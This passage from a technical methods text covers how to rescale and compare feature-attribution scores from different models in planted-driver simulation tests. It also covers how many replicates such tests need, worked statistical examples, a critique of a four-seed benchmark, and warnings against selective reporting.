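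Standardising the inputs does not put the scores of different models on a common scale. Ombiro and Shibwabo standardised the inputs for four of their seven models, but the SHAP values were in log-odds for one of the four and in probabilities for the other three. *AGOP-IxG* standardises the inputs before training and scales the attributions separately afterwards, dividing them by their total.

How inputs are scaled can also affect the accuracy of attributions. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained neural networks on 12 equally strong inputs and compared three treatments: leaving the inputs unscaled, standardising them, and dividing each by its largest absolute value. They repeated each setting 200 times. For nonlinear effects, methods that measure contributions relative to zero became less accurate and less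 stable unless the inputs were standardised. Standardising makes zero the mean of every input, while under the other two treatments zero can be an unusual value. For methods that let the user choose a baseline, setting it to each input's mean solved the problem.

### Six ways to rescale the margin

Most rescalings divide every score of a model by the same number. Some also subtract a constant first, but this leaves the mean margin unchanged, so only the divisor matters. Common choices are:

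- The total of the absolute scores, which turns the scores into shares.
- The highest score, so that the top input gets 1. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) uses this to compare a logistic regression with a neural network.
- The range, after subtracting the lowest score. The scores then run from 0 to 1. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, do this before they combine the scores of several attribution methods.
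- The standard deviation of all the scores, after subtracting their mean. The results are called z-scores.
- The standard deviation of the irrelevant inputs' scores. This requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

A sixth option is to replace the scores with ranks, here from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest.

The table gives the mean margin under each rescaling. Model C, from the previous section, gave one driver a score of 500 and the other two zero. The standard deviation of all ten scores uses the population formula, which divides the sum of squares by 10. The standard deviation of the seven irrelevant scores uses the sample formula, which divides by 6.

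| Rescaling | Model A | Model B | Higher of A and B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.29 | 0.129 | not comparable | 160.95 |
| Total absolute score | 0.187 | 0.068 | A | 0.298 |
| Highest score | 0.486 | 0.429 | A | 0.322 |
| Range | 0.506 | 0.643 | B | 0.322 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 1.67 | 1.98 | B | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of irrelevant scores | 7.1 | 3.9 | A | 47.3 |
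| Ranks | 4.52 | 5.00 | B | −1.67 |

Models A and B each win three times. Model B gives every input a score of at least 0.10, and this baseline makes up more than half of its total score. The baseline puts Model B at a disadvantage when scores are divided by the total or the highest score, but it doesn't affect the range or the standard deviation.

Model A's three drivers have very different scores (50, 30 and 10), which increases the standard deviation of all ten scores and so reduces its standardised margin. Dividing by the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores alone leaves out the drivers, so Model A ranks first again. However, a standard deviation from only seven scores is imprecise, and a single input can change it a lot. Without X4, the irrelevant input with the highest score, Model A's standardised margin would be 11.7 instead of 7.1.

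Model C does best under two of the rescalings, although it misses two of the three drivers. Rescaling removes the units, but the mean margin remains just as sensitive to one very high score.

Two of the rescalings turn the margin into a metric from the previous section. If no score is negative, dividing by the total gives

standardised margin = (1/r) × (1 − noise mass / chance level of noise mass)

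where r is the number of drivers. For Model A this is 1/3 × (1 − 0.308/0.70) = 0.187. With ranks, the margin equals p × (AUC − 0.5), where p is the number of inputs, so Model A gets 10 × (0.952 − 0.5) = 4.52. A study that already reports noise mass and AUC learns nothing new about a design from these two versions of the margin.

Ranks are also popular for combining several models. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) divides the scores within each of three models by a common factor, ranks them, and takes each input's median rank across the models. The division doesn't change the ranks within a model, so it matters only for breaking ties between median ranks. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026) also reports the standard deviation of each input's rank across models, to find inputs whose importance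 depends heavily on the choice of model. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, which a margin is meant to measure.

### Choosing a rescaling in advance

The choice of rescaling can change which method wins, so researchers should make that choice and give their reasons before they see the results. Otherwise they can try several rescalings and report the one that favours their own method.

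Standardisation should take into account whether a score of zero means "no importance". Walker, Simon and colleagues argue in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that a quality metric should not change when all attributions are multiplied by a constant, but should change when a constant is added to them. Of the two operations, only multiplying preserves the ratio between two inputs' scores. When they added 10% of the highest attribution to every pixel of a heat map, a standard insertion test gave the altered map the same result as the original.

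This argument supports dividing by the total or the highest score. It is less convincing for tree impurity than for permutation importance, because chance splits create a baseline in impurity scores that an analyst might reasonably want to remove. Using the standard deviation of the irrelevant features' scores suits an analyst who mainly wants to tell drivers from noise.

The worst-case margin needs less care, because dividing it by a positive number never changes its sign. Banegas-Luna and colleagues divide it by the lowest driver score and multiply by 100, which gives −20% for Model A and 23% for Model B. To avoid dividing by zero, they replace any driver score below 0.00001 with 0.00001. Model C's lowest driver score is zero, so its result would be −120,000,000%, and a single replicate like this would dominate any average.

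### The ceiling of the z-scored margin

A z-scored mean margin has a maximum that depends on the share of inputs that are drivers. Call this share q, the mean margin M and the standard deviation of all the scores σ. The average driver score lies (1 − q)M above the overall average, and the average irrelevant score lies qM below it. The variance due to the difference between the two groups is therefore

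q × (1 − q)²M² + (1 − q) × q²M² = q(1 − q)M²

The total variance σ² also includes the differences within each group, so it cannot be smaller than this. Rearranging gives

M/σ ≤ 1/√(q(1 − q))

The margin reaches this ceiling if all the drivers have the same score and all the irrelevant inputs share a lower one. With three drivers among ten inputs, q is 0.3 and the ceiling is 2.18. The ceiling is 3.33 with one driver among ten and 4.21 with three among fifty. A method that gave every driver 1 and every irrelevant input 0 would reach the ceiling in all three designs, so its z-scored margin would almost double between the first and the last even though it worked equally well in both. Researchers should therefore not compare z-scored margins across designs with different shares of drivers.

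Dividing the z-scored margin by its ceiling gives the correlation between an input's score and its driver status, coded as 1 for drivers and 0 for irrelevant inputs. This correlation is 0.77 for Model A, 0.91 for Model B and 0.50 for Model C. Its maximum is 1 in every design, and it is easier to interpret than a margin of 1.67 or 1.98.

The correlation still depends somewhat on the share of drivers, because the gap between the average scores of drivers and other inputs contributes less to the total variance when drivers are rare. If both groups have the same standard deviation and their averages are three within-group standard deviations apart, the correlation is 0.81 with three drivers among ten inputs but 0.58 with three among fifty.

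Margins based on the total score also have a ceiling, provided no score is negative. With r drivers, the ceiling is 1/r, which is 0.33 for three drivers and 1 for a single driver. A perfect result on three drivers would therefore look worse than a mediocre result on one.

### Comparison with shuffled inputs

The divisors so far come from the scores themselves. A researcher can instead standardise against the scores that inputs get from the same model when they cannot matter. One way is to repeatedly shuffle the outcome and refit the model, recording the scores each input gets by chance. The standardised score is the input's real score minus the average of its chance scores, divided by their standard deviation.

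Suppose X3's score averages 6 by chance in Model A, with a standard deviation of 3, and 0.15 in Model B, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its real scores of 10 and 0.26 are then 1.3 and 3.7 standard deviations above its chance average in each model. The Model B score is much harder to explain by chance, even though it is far smaller in the original units.

Another way is to add shadow inputs, which are shuffled copies of the real inputs. The researcher fits the model to both sets together and counts a real input as important if, for example, it outscores every shadow input. This takes fewer refits but doubles the number of inputs, so the drivers may be harder to identify.

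Both procedures also work on real data, because they do not require knowing the true drivers. Janitza notes, in work on random forests, that importance scores have no natural cutoff between important and unimportant inputs, and researchers developed tests based on shuffling to provide one. In a planted test, the irrelevant inputs already serve much the same purpose as shadow inputs.

Comparing each input's score with that of a shuffled copy can also correct a bias that dividing every score by the same number, such as the total, cannot remove. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed that random forest importance scores are unreliable when inputs differ in measurement scale or number of categories. If an irrelevant input with 20 categories gets an undeserved high score, its shuffled copy should get one too.

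When scores are standardised against chance, a driver's score usually rises with the number of rows, even if its importance stays the same, because chance scores vary less with more data. The standardised score therefore measures how strong the evidence is that an input matters, not how much it matters.

### A scaled score that grows with the number of trees

An older way of scaling permutation importance in random forests shows how a divisor can introduce a new problem. Each tree in the forest gives an input its own importance, the drop in accuracy after shuffling that input, and the raw score is the average over all trees. The scaled version is

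scaled score = raw score / (standard deviation across trees / √number of trees)

The scaled score depends on the number of trees, which the analyst can set to any value. Its proponents suggested using it to test whether an input's importance is zero, but its formula uses the number of trees where an ordinary test statistic would use the number of cases. Going from 100 trees to 500 multiplies the scaled score by √5, or about 2.2, even if the raw score stays the same.

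In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) simulated data with five inputs, one of which was a driver. They varied the driver's strength, the number of cases (100, 200 or 500) and the number of trees (100, 200 or 500), and ran 1,000 replicates of each combination. The raw score rose with the driver's strength and the number of cases and didn't depend on the number of trees. The scaled score rose with the number of trees and fell as the number of cases grew. In large samples with few trees, the test never detected the driver.

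The fall with increasing sample size happened because the standard deviation across trees grew faster than the raw score. Strobl and Zeileis conclude that the test cannot support any claim of significance, while the raw score behaves as desired.

This scaling can also distort comparisons between models. If one forest has 200 trees and another has 500, the second gets a scaled margin about 1.6 times as large for the same raw scores. Dividing by the total score afterwards cancels this effect, because the number of trees changes every input's score by the same factor. It does not undo the division by each input's own standard deviation, which is larger for strong drivers and so shrinks their scores relative to those of weaker ones. Dividing all the raw scores by one number is safer.

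### When scores answer different questions

A common unit is of little use if two attribution methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright sort methods for neural networks into four groups:

- Gradient methods measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in an input.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as multiplying the gradient by the input's value, estimate the input's contribution relative to a baseline that is built into the method, often zero.
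- Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients, measure the contribution relative to a baseline the user chooses.
- Shapley-based methods measure it relative to the average prediction.

One of their examples contains the terms X₁ + X₂, where X₁ has a mean of 0, X₂ has a mean of 2 and both have a variance of 1. If X₂ equals 2 and the network has learned the function perfectly, the gradient for X₂ is 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. With the mean as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0, and Shapley-based methods also give about 0. All of these scores are correct, but the methods measure different quantities.

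The baseline also changes the global scores. If X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed, the average absolute contribution relative to the mean is 0.80 for both inputs. Relative to zero, it is still 0.80 for X₁ but 2.02 for X₂. X₂ now seems two and a half times as important as X₁, although both inputs have the same effect and variance. Dividing both scores by the same number does not correct this, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

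Koenen and Wright found that, apart from the gradient methods and one other, most methods gave local scores nearly proportional to the true contributions once the inputs were standardised. They conclude that much of the disagreement between methods comes from the baseline. Converting the scores to ranks makes this disagreement more visible, since a change of baseline can reorder the inputs.

Koenen and Wright's results for ranks also show that a method can fail one test and pass another. For numerical inputs, the correlation between gradients and the true local contributions was around zero. They then simulated 20 inputs, 10 of them drivers, took the ten highest absolute scores for each test case, and averaged the F1 score over 1,000 cases and 500 repetitions. In this test, plain gradients identified the drivers almost perfectly when effects were linear.

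With a linear effect, the gradient is the same in every case. It therefore doesn't reflect how the contribution varies between cases, but it is always larger for a driver than for an irrelevant input. A driver's contribution is close to zero whenever the driver is near its baseline, which lowers its rank in that case. Researchers who want a global ranking should therefore average the absolute scores over cases before ranking the inputs, or at least state that they ranked each case separately.

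Methods for image networks raise a similar problem, because some explain only the last layers of a network while others explain all of it. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four images in a grid and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct one. This share lies between 0 and 1 for every method, and evenly spread attribution would score 0.25. Even with this common scale, the comparison was unfair because explaining only the last layers is easier. When Rao and colleagues applied all methods to the same layers, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

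*Shapley in Context* (2026) also warns about comparing different inputs in different models. It concludes, for example, that Shapley values cannot show that gross margin matters more to Amazon than earnings do to Tesla. Planted tests avoid this problem if every model gets the same inputs and predicts the same outcome.

### Rescale within each replicate

The total score can vary widely from one replicate to the next, so researchers should rescale the scores within each replicate before averaging the results. Suppose a model's scores add up to 100 in one replicate and 1,000 in another, with mean margins of 20 and 50. Rescaling first gives 0.20 and 0.05, an average of 0.125. Averaging first gives 35/550, or 0.064, because the second replicate counts ten times as much as the first.

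Some researchers rescale scores separately for each decision. *Outraged AI* (2025) trains separate models for different groups of decision-makers and divides each decision's SHAP values by the sum of their absolute values, keeping the signs. This makes the groups easier to compare. But a prediction close to the average often leaves little to attribute, so its shares may be mostly noise, and they count as much as those from a prediction with strong evidence behind it.

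Banegas-Luna and colleagues reduce the influence of uncertain predictions by weighting each one by 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.50 has a weight of 0, and a prediction of 0.99 has a weight of 0.96. The weight depends only on the model's confidence, so a confident but wrong prediction also gets nearly full weight.

If every score in a replicate is zero, most standardised margins are undefined, as is noise mass. Leaving out these replicates makes the model look better than it is, because it detected no drivers in them. Their raw margin is zero, so it is reasonable to set the standardised margin to zero too and report how often this happened.

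Scores close to zero are harder to notice than scores of exactly zero. Dividing all of Model B's scores by 1,000 would leave every standardised margin in the table unchanged. A model that hardly uses any of its inputs can therefore look as good as one that relies heavily on the drivers. Reporting the total raw score, divided by the variance of the outcome where this makes sense, would show the difference.

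### Faithfulness scores have model-specific limits

Metrics that assess attributions by the model's own behaviour also need a common scale. One of these, comprehensiveness, is a deletion test that removes inputs from the highest-scored to the lowest and averages the drop in the model's output over all the steps.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses two simple models to show that AOPC, the average drop in a model's output as inputs are removed, depends partly on how many inputs the model uses. Both models are weighted sums of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The attributions are exactly right for both. Removing the inputs one by one, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second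 model, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model seems to have better explanations only because it relies mostly on one input.

Their solution is to find the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for a given model and input, and to rescale the score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

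Both simple models then get a perfect score of 1. An exact calculation has to try every order of the inputs, which is about 479 million orders for 12 inputs. Edin and colleagues therefore also provide an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders.

Tests of the correction covered twelve language models and five collections of text. For short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

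Normalising changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods in nine out of ten comparisons. In the most extreme case, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined. Comparing methods on a single model is less risky, although the experiments do not rule out changes in those rankings too.

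Scores still differed between models after normalisation. On longer reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates the simplifying assumptions that attribution methods make, but did not test this.

### A poorly fitted model stays poorly fitted

If a model failed to learn a driver, that driver stays low on the list after any of these divisions. Converting the scores to ranks doesn't correct this, and neither does averaging over several models if enough of them missed the same driver.

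Banegas-Luna and colleagues combined explanations from six kinds of model on six simulated data sets with known drivers. They used voting, which counts how often each input appears among the highest-scored ones and so needs no common scale. Voting did worse on three of the data sets, and on all three at least the k-nearest neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar known cases, had learned the task poorly.

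Researchers should therefore check predictive performance before they compare standardised margins, just as they should before they interpret raw scores.

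## How many repetitions are enough?

The scores of Models A and B in the invented example come from one replicate, and another draw of the data could reverse their order. The number of repetitions needed depends on how far apart the methods' scores are and on what changes from one run to the next.

### Four different sample sizes

A test on planted data has four sample sizes, and increasing one of them does little about the errors that come from another.

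- Training rows are the cases each model learns from. With too few, a model may miss a weak driver.
- Evaluation rows are the cases on which the researcher calculates the scores. With too few, the scores describe the fitted model imprecisely.
- Internal draws are random choices within the attribution method, such as the orders in which SHAP reveals the inputs.
- Replicates are complete runs of the simulation, each with new data.

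When the evaluation set is small, a ranking can change depending on which rows are sampled, even if the model stays the same. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) fitted boosted trees to bicycle rental data and ranked seven inputs by their global SHAP values on each of 1,000 random samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with month and working day swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

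Exact attribution scores often take too long to compute. The Shapley value of one input among 20 involves all 524,288 subsets of the other 19, so software usually samples some of them. LIME also uses random samples. These random draws matter because rerunning either method on the same model and case can produce different top inputs, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

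More replicates make the average result at a given training size more precise, but they do not correct errors that come from small training samples. Vey, Heinze and Kieser (2026), in *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data*, simulated 500 data sets in every scenario, and the importance rankings still came closer to the truth as the training data grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. A hit rate should therefore be reported with its training size.

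### What changes from one run to the next

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. If a researcher changes only the training seed, the data stay the same and any differences in the results come from the randomness of training. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned a speech network with nine seeds on the same recordings. The tasks were to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent of a spoken command, and average accuracy was at least 99% on each.

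For every pair of models, Shen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 20% of each recording. With random scores, these portions would overlap by 20% on average. When the methods scored the recordings in fine detail, the median overlap was below 60% for most combinations of method, task and type of input. It was much higher for the intent task when the method altered whole words at a time. Nine models form 36 pairs, but each model appears in eight of them, so the evidence comes from only nine training runs per task.

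Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between the networks, since a speaker's voice offers many redundant clues.

Splitting one data set again into training and test rows changes a little more, but two training sets that each contain a random 80% of the data share, on average, 80% of their rows. Any chance pattern in the full data set will therefore appear in most of the splits. Caraker and colleagues changed both the splits and the seeds when they counted rank flips among correlated inputs.

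Only new data sets show how a method performs over the whole data-generating process. Suppose a method's average capture varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 between data sets and 0.05 between training seeds on the same data set. If a researcher trains 100 networks on one data set, the standard error calculated from the 100 results is only 0.005, but the real uncertainty of their average is about 0.10 because all the networks share that data set. Training one network on each of 20 new data sets gives a standard error of 0.025 with a fifth as many training runs.

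Replicates can also overlap by accident. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, give an example with four values per data set, in which each replicate starts one step further along the same sequence of random numbers, so the second data set repeats three of the four values in the first. They recommend setting the seed once, at the start, and saving the generator's state before each replicate so that the researcher can recreate any run that fails.

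### The uncertainty of a hit rate

Each replicate is either a hit (1) or a miss (0). If the true hit rate is h, a single replicate has a variance of h(1 − h), and the observed rate over B independent replicates has a standard error of

√(h(1 − h)/B)

This is the Monte Carlo standard error of the hit rate. Morris and colleagues recommend reporting such an error with every simulation result. They reviewed 100 articles with simulations from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard error. Of the 87 articles they counted as reporting the number of replicates, only four gave any reason for that number.

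The table compares the formula, with the observed rate in place of h, with exact 95% intervals.

| Hits | Observed rate | Standard error | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.55 to 0.997 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 810 of 900 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

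The standard error formula fails when every replicate is a hit, because it gives zero. The exact interval instead uses the probability of the observed result. A method with a true hit rate of 0.478 would get five hits in five with probability 0.478⁵ = 0.025, so five hits in five do not rule out a rate that low. Even ten hits in ten are compatible with a rate of 0.69.

Five replicates can be enough to give good evidence that a method beats guessing. With three drivers among ten inputs, guessing gets five hits in a row only 0.2% of the time. But five hits in five still leave open whether the method succeeds half the time or always.

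A researcher can also use the formula to calculate the number of replicates in advance. A standard error of 0.01 requires 900 replicates if the hit rate is 0.9 and 2,500 if it is 0.5. Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, chose 2,000 replicates this way. They based the calculation on how often a confidence interval contains the true value. With 2,000 replicates, the standard error of that share is about 0.005 if the true share is 95% and about 0.011 in the worst case, 50%.

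For capture, AUC or a margin, the standard error is the standard deviation across the B replicates divided by √B. Researchers don't know that standard deviation beforehand, so they estimate it from a pilot run. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, ran 100 pilot replicates per scenario to plan a study of prediction error. They wanted a standard error of 0.0001, had 10,000 test cases per replicate and estimated that the variance of a single case's squared error was at most 0.2. They therefore needed 0.2/(10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 replicates.

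The calculation mixes up two of the four sample sizes by treating all 20 million test cases as independent, although the 10,000 cases in each replicate share one fitted model. If some fitted models are better than others, the true standard error is larger than 0.0001. A safer calculation would have averaged the error within each pilot replicate and used the variance of those averages.

### Is one method better than another?

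Comparing two methods takes more replicates than judging one, because both results are uncertain. Suppose one method gets 9 hits in 10 runs and another gets 7 in 10 on different data sets. If the four misses were spread at random over the 20 runs, there would be a 58% chance of a split at least as uneven as one to three (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.58), so the result is no evidence of a difference.

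With ten replicates per method, a method with ten hits would differ significantly (p below 0.05) from another only if the other had five hits or fewer. With five replicates per method, the difference between a perfect method and another would be significant only if the other had at most one hit.

A researcher needs many replicates to be fairly sure of detecting even a large difference in hit rate. Distinguishing a true hit rate of 0.90 from one of 0.80 with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) takes about 200 replicates per method. Distinguishing 0.95 from 0.90 takes about 435.

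### Testing methods on the same data sets

Researchers can use many fewer replicates if they give every method the same simulated data. Some data sets are hard for all methods, and comparing the methods on each data set removes this shared difficulty. Morris and colleagues advise using the same data even when the methods run in different software, by generating the data once and exporting them.

McNemar's test is appropriate for comparing hits, and it uses only the data sets on which the methods disagree. Suppose that on 100 shared data sets, one method has 90 hits and the other has 80. Both succeed on 79 data sets and both fail on 9. The first method alone succeeds on 11, and the second alone on 1. If the methods were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would have a probability of 0.006. Fisher's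 test on the same totals, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.07.

The p-value also depends on how many data sets the methods disagree on, which the totals don't show. With the same totals of 90 and 80 hits, the methods could have disagreed on 30 data sets, with the first method alone scoring a hit on 20 and the second alone on 10. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of 0.10. A study therefore has to publish the number of disagreements or, better, the result for every data set. If the methods disagree as rarely as in the first case, about 90 shared data sets are enough for 80% power, compared with 200 separate ones per method.

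The researcher subtracts one method's separation margin from the other's on each data set and analyses the differences. The margins in this invented example are on a common scale.

| Data set | Method 1 | Method 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

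When both methods are run on the same data sets, the 95% interval for the difference between their margins is 0.03 to 0.07, because the difference hardly varies even though the margins themselves do. If the same margins had come from different data sets, the interval would be −0.17 to 0.27. If the two methods' margins have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, pairing narrows the interval as much as multiplying the number of replicates by 1/(1 − r), which is five when r is 0.8.

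The paired interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. A sign test, which counts only how often each method wins, does not require this assumption. But even if one method wins all five replicates, the p-value is 0.06, so a sign test on five replicates can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Three numbers that can follow a ± sign

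The number after a ± sign may be a standard deviation, a standard error or a measure of the spread between scenarios, and readers need to know which.

The standard deviation over replicates measures how much the result varies from one data set to the next, which matters to an analyst who has only one data set. The standard error measures how precisely the study estimates the average result. As replicates are added, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value, while the standard error shrinks towards zero. With four replicates, the standard error is half the standard deviation.

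The spread between scenarios shows how much performance depends on the design, such as the number of inputs or the noise. If a method's hit rate is 1.00 in one scenario and 0.50 in another, more replicates will not remove that difference. In the 50-replicate study by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, for example, the error bars show the spread between scenarios, while the appendix gives median Monte Carlo standard errors for rank correlation of 0.003 to 0.026, depending on the definition of importance.

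### A benchmark with four seeds

The benchmark in Raj Katakam's *AGOP-IxG* illustrates what a few replicates can and cannot establish. The paper proposes a local attribution method of the same name, which starts from the gradient, amplifies the directions in which gradients were large across the training data, drops the weakest directions, and multiplies the result by each input's distance from its mean.

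Katakam compares the method with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain input × gradient on three tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 inputs and three classes. Every class has a score that depends on some of the inputs (the drivers), and the outcome is the class with the highest score after noise is added. In the linear task, the class scores are weighted sums of the same five drivers. The sparse nonlinear task also has five drivers, which act through sines, cosines, squares and products. The interaction task has six, which act mostly in pairs, as in x₀x₁ + x₂.

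Each of the four seeds generates new data and a new network for every task, so the four runs are true replicates. Each table cell gives the average rank correlation with the true scores, the top-k precision and the noise mass, in that order. Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for noise mass.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.895 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.514 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.521 / 0.402 |
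| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.801 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.515 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.478 / 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.685 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.441 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.463 / 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 / 0.643 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.440 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.467 / 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.915 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.423 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.367 / 0.629 |

Some of these numbers look worse than they are because many inputs have a true score of zero. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 do, so even a method that ranks the drivers perfectly cannot exceed a rank correlation of 0.76 if it gives the irrelevant inputs slightly different scores. In the nonlinear tasks, each class score depends on only two to four inputs. If the true scores come from the winning class alone, as they do in the linear task, some of the "true" top five or six inputs are tied at zero, which may be why no method's precision exceeds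 0.53 in these tasks.

The next table compares AGOP-IxG with its closest rival in each case. Positive differences favour AGOP-IxG. The approximate 95% intervals assume the published standard deviations are sample standard deviations from four unpaired replicates.

| Task | Metric | Closest rival | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | rank correlation | LIME | 0.011 | −0.051 to 0.073 |
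| Linear | top-k precision | LIME | −0.020 | −0.100 to 0.060 |
| Linear | noise mass | SHAP | 0.094 | 0.065 to 0.123 |
| Sparse nonlinear | rank correlation | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.003 to 0.013 |
| Sparse nonlinear | top-k precision | SHAP | −0.001 | −0.019 to 0.017 |
| Sparse nonlinear | noise mass | SHAP | 0.165 | 0.141 to 0.189 |
| Interaction | rank correlation | SHAP | 0.068 | 0.061 to 0.075 |
| Interaction | top-k precision | SHAP | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.054 |
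| Interaction | noise mass | SHAP | 0.094 | 0.086 to 0.102 |

Even with four seeds, five of the nine advantages have intervals that exclude zero, including all three for noise mass. The other four intervals contain zero. On the linear task, LIME's top-k precision is 0.915 (standard deviation 0.051) and AGOP-IxG's is 0.895 (standard deviation 0.040). LIME's lead of 0.02 could be anything from a deficit of 0.06 to a lead of 0.10.

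Katakam writes that the rankings were stable across seeds but reports no results for individual seeds. The small standard deviations on the interaction task make this easy to believe. On the sparse task, a gap of 0.001 in top-k precision with a standard deviation of 0.012 does not show which method is better.

Comparing the methods seed by seed could narrow the intervals, since all five explained the same networks. The linear task would probably benefit most. Its standard deviations for precision, 0.040 to 0.067, are several times those of the other tasks, probably because each seed also draws new weights for the drivers, and some draws are likely to be harder for every method.

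Katakam leaves significance tests to future work and suggests the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two unpaired groups. With four seeds per method, its p-value cannot fall below 0.029, and it reaches that minimum only if all four results of one method exceed all four of the other. The paired version's p-value cannot fall below 0.125, so that test could not confirm even the largest gaps in the table.

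Running more seeds would have been practical. Detecting a true gap of 0.02 in precision on the linear task would take about 80 unpaired seeds, or about 20 paired seeds if the methods' results had a correlation of 0.8. Each seed takes about a minute of training and 50 seconds of attribution for this task, so 80 seeds would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Katakam also tested the methods on two real data sets by replacing the highest-scored inputs with their averages, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. On data about adult incomes, AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods. The area under its accuracy curve was 0.4005, against 0.3940 for the best method, where lower is better. This difference is probably real, since the standard deviations were at most 0.0023, but it is only 1.7%. The data also stayed the same across seeds, so the standard deviations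 don't measure how much the result would vary in a new sample of people.

### Picking the winner afterwards

The intervals and tests so far assume that the researcher chose the comparison before seeing the results. Suppose ten methods all have a true hit rate of 0.80 and each runs on its own ten data sets. There is a 68% chance that at least one method scores ten out of ten, and the highest observed hit rate averages 0.97. With 900 data sets per method, it would average about 0.82. The same bias arises when a researcher tries ten settings of one method and reports the best. Running the winner again on new data sets gives an unbiased estimate of its hit rate.

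Adding replicates until the favoured method is significantly better also produces false winners. If two methods are equally good and the researcher tests the difference at five evenly spaced points as replicates are added, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%, rather than 5% with a single test. Pawel and colleagues list this practice as questionable in simulation studies, along with trying several random seeds and keeping the most favourable one.

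More replicates do not correct for a biased choice of scenarios. Pawel and colleagues demonstrated this with a method they invented, AINET, which uses importance scores from a random forest to adjust the penalties in an elastic net. They had no reason to expect it to predict better than an ordinary elastic net, and it performed virtually the same in the 128 scenarios they had planned.

They then made AINET look good in three steps. First, they added a nonlinear effect and made most inputs irrelevant, which helped AINET against plain logistic regression. Second, they removed the ordinary elastic net from the comparison. Third, they reported only the scenarios with few cases per input, where AINET did best. Each step has a plausible excuse, such as a journal's page limit. The plan called for 2,000 replicates per scenario, so chance explains little of the result. The published intervals would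 have been narrow and correct, but they would still have given readers a false impression of how well AINET performs.

In a planted test, a researcher can choose the correlation between inputs, the cutoff k, how to rescale the scores and how to treat proxies, and each choice can change which method ranks first.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A written protocol limits this freedom. Morris and colleagues propose a scheme called ADEMP, after the initials of its five parts. For a planted test, the parts could be filled in as follows:

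- Aims: for example, to find out whether SHAP or permutation importance ranks drivers higher when inputs are correlated.
- Data-generating mechanisms: the generating functions, correlations, noise levels and training sizes.
- Estimands: the definition of importance behind the answer key, and the treatment of proxies and redundant pairs.
- Methods: the models and attribution methods, with their settings and the effort spent on tuning each.
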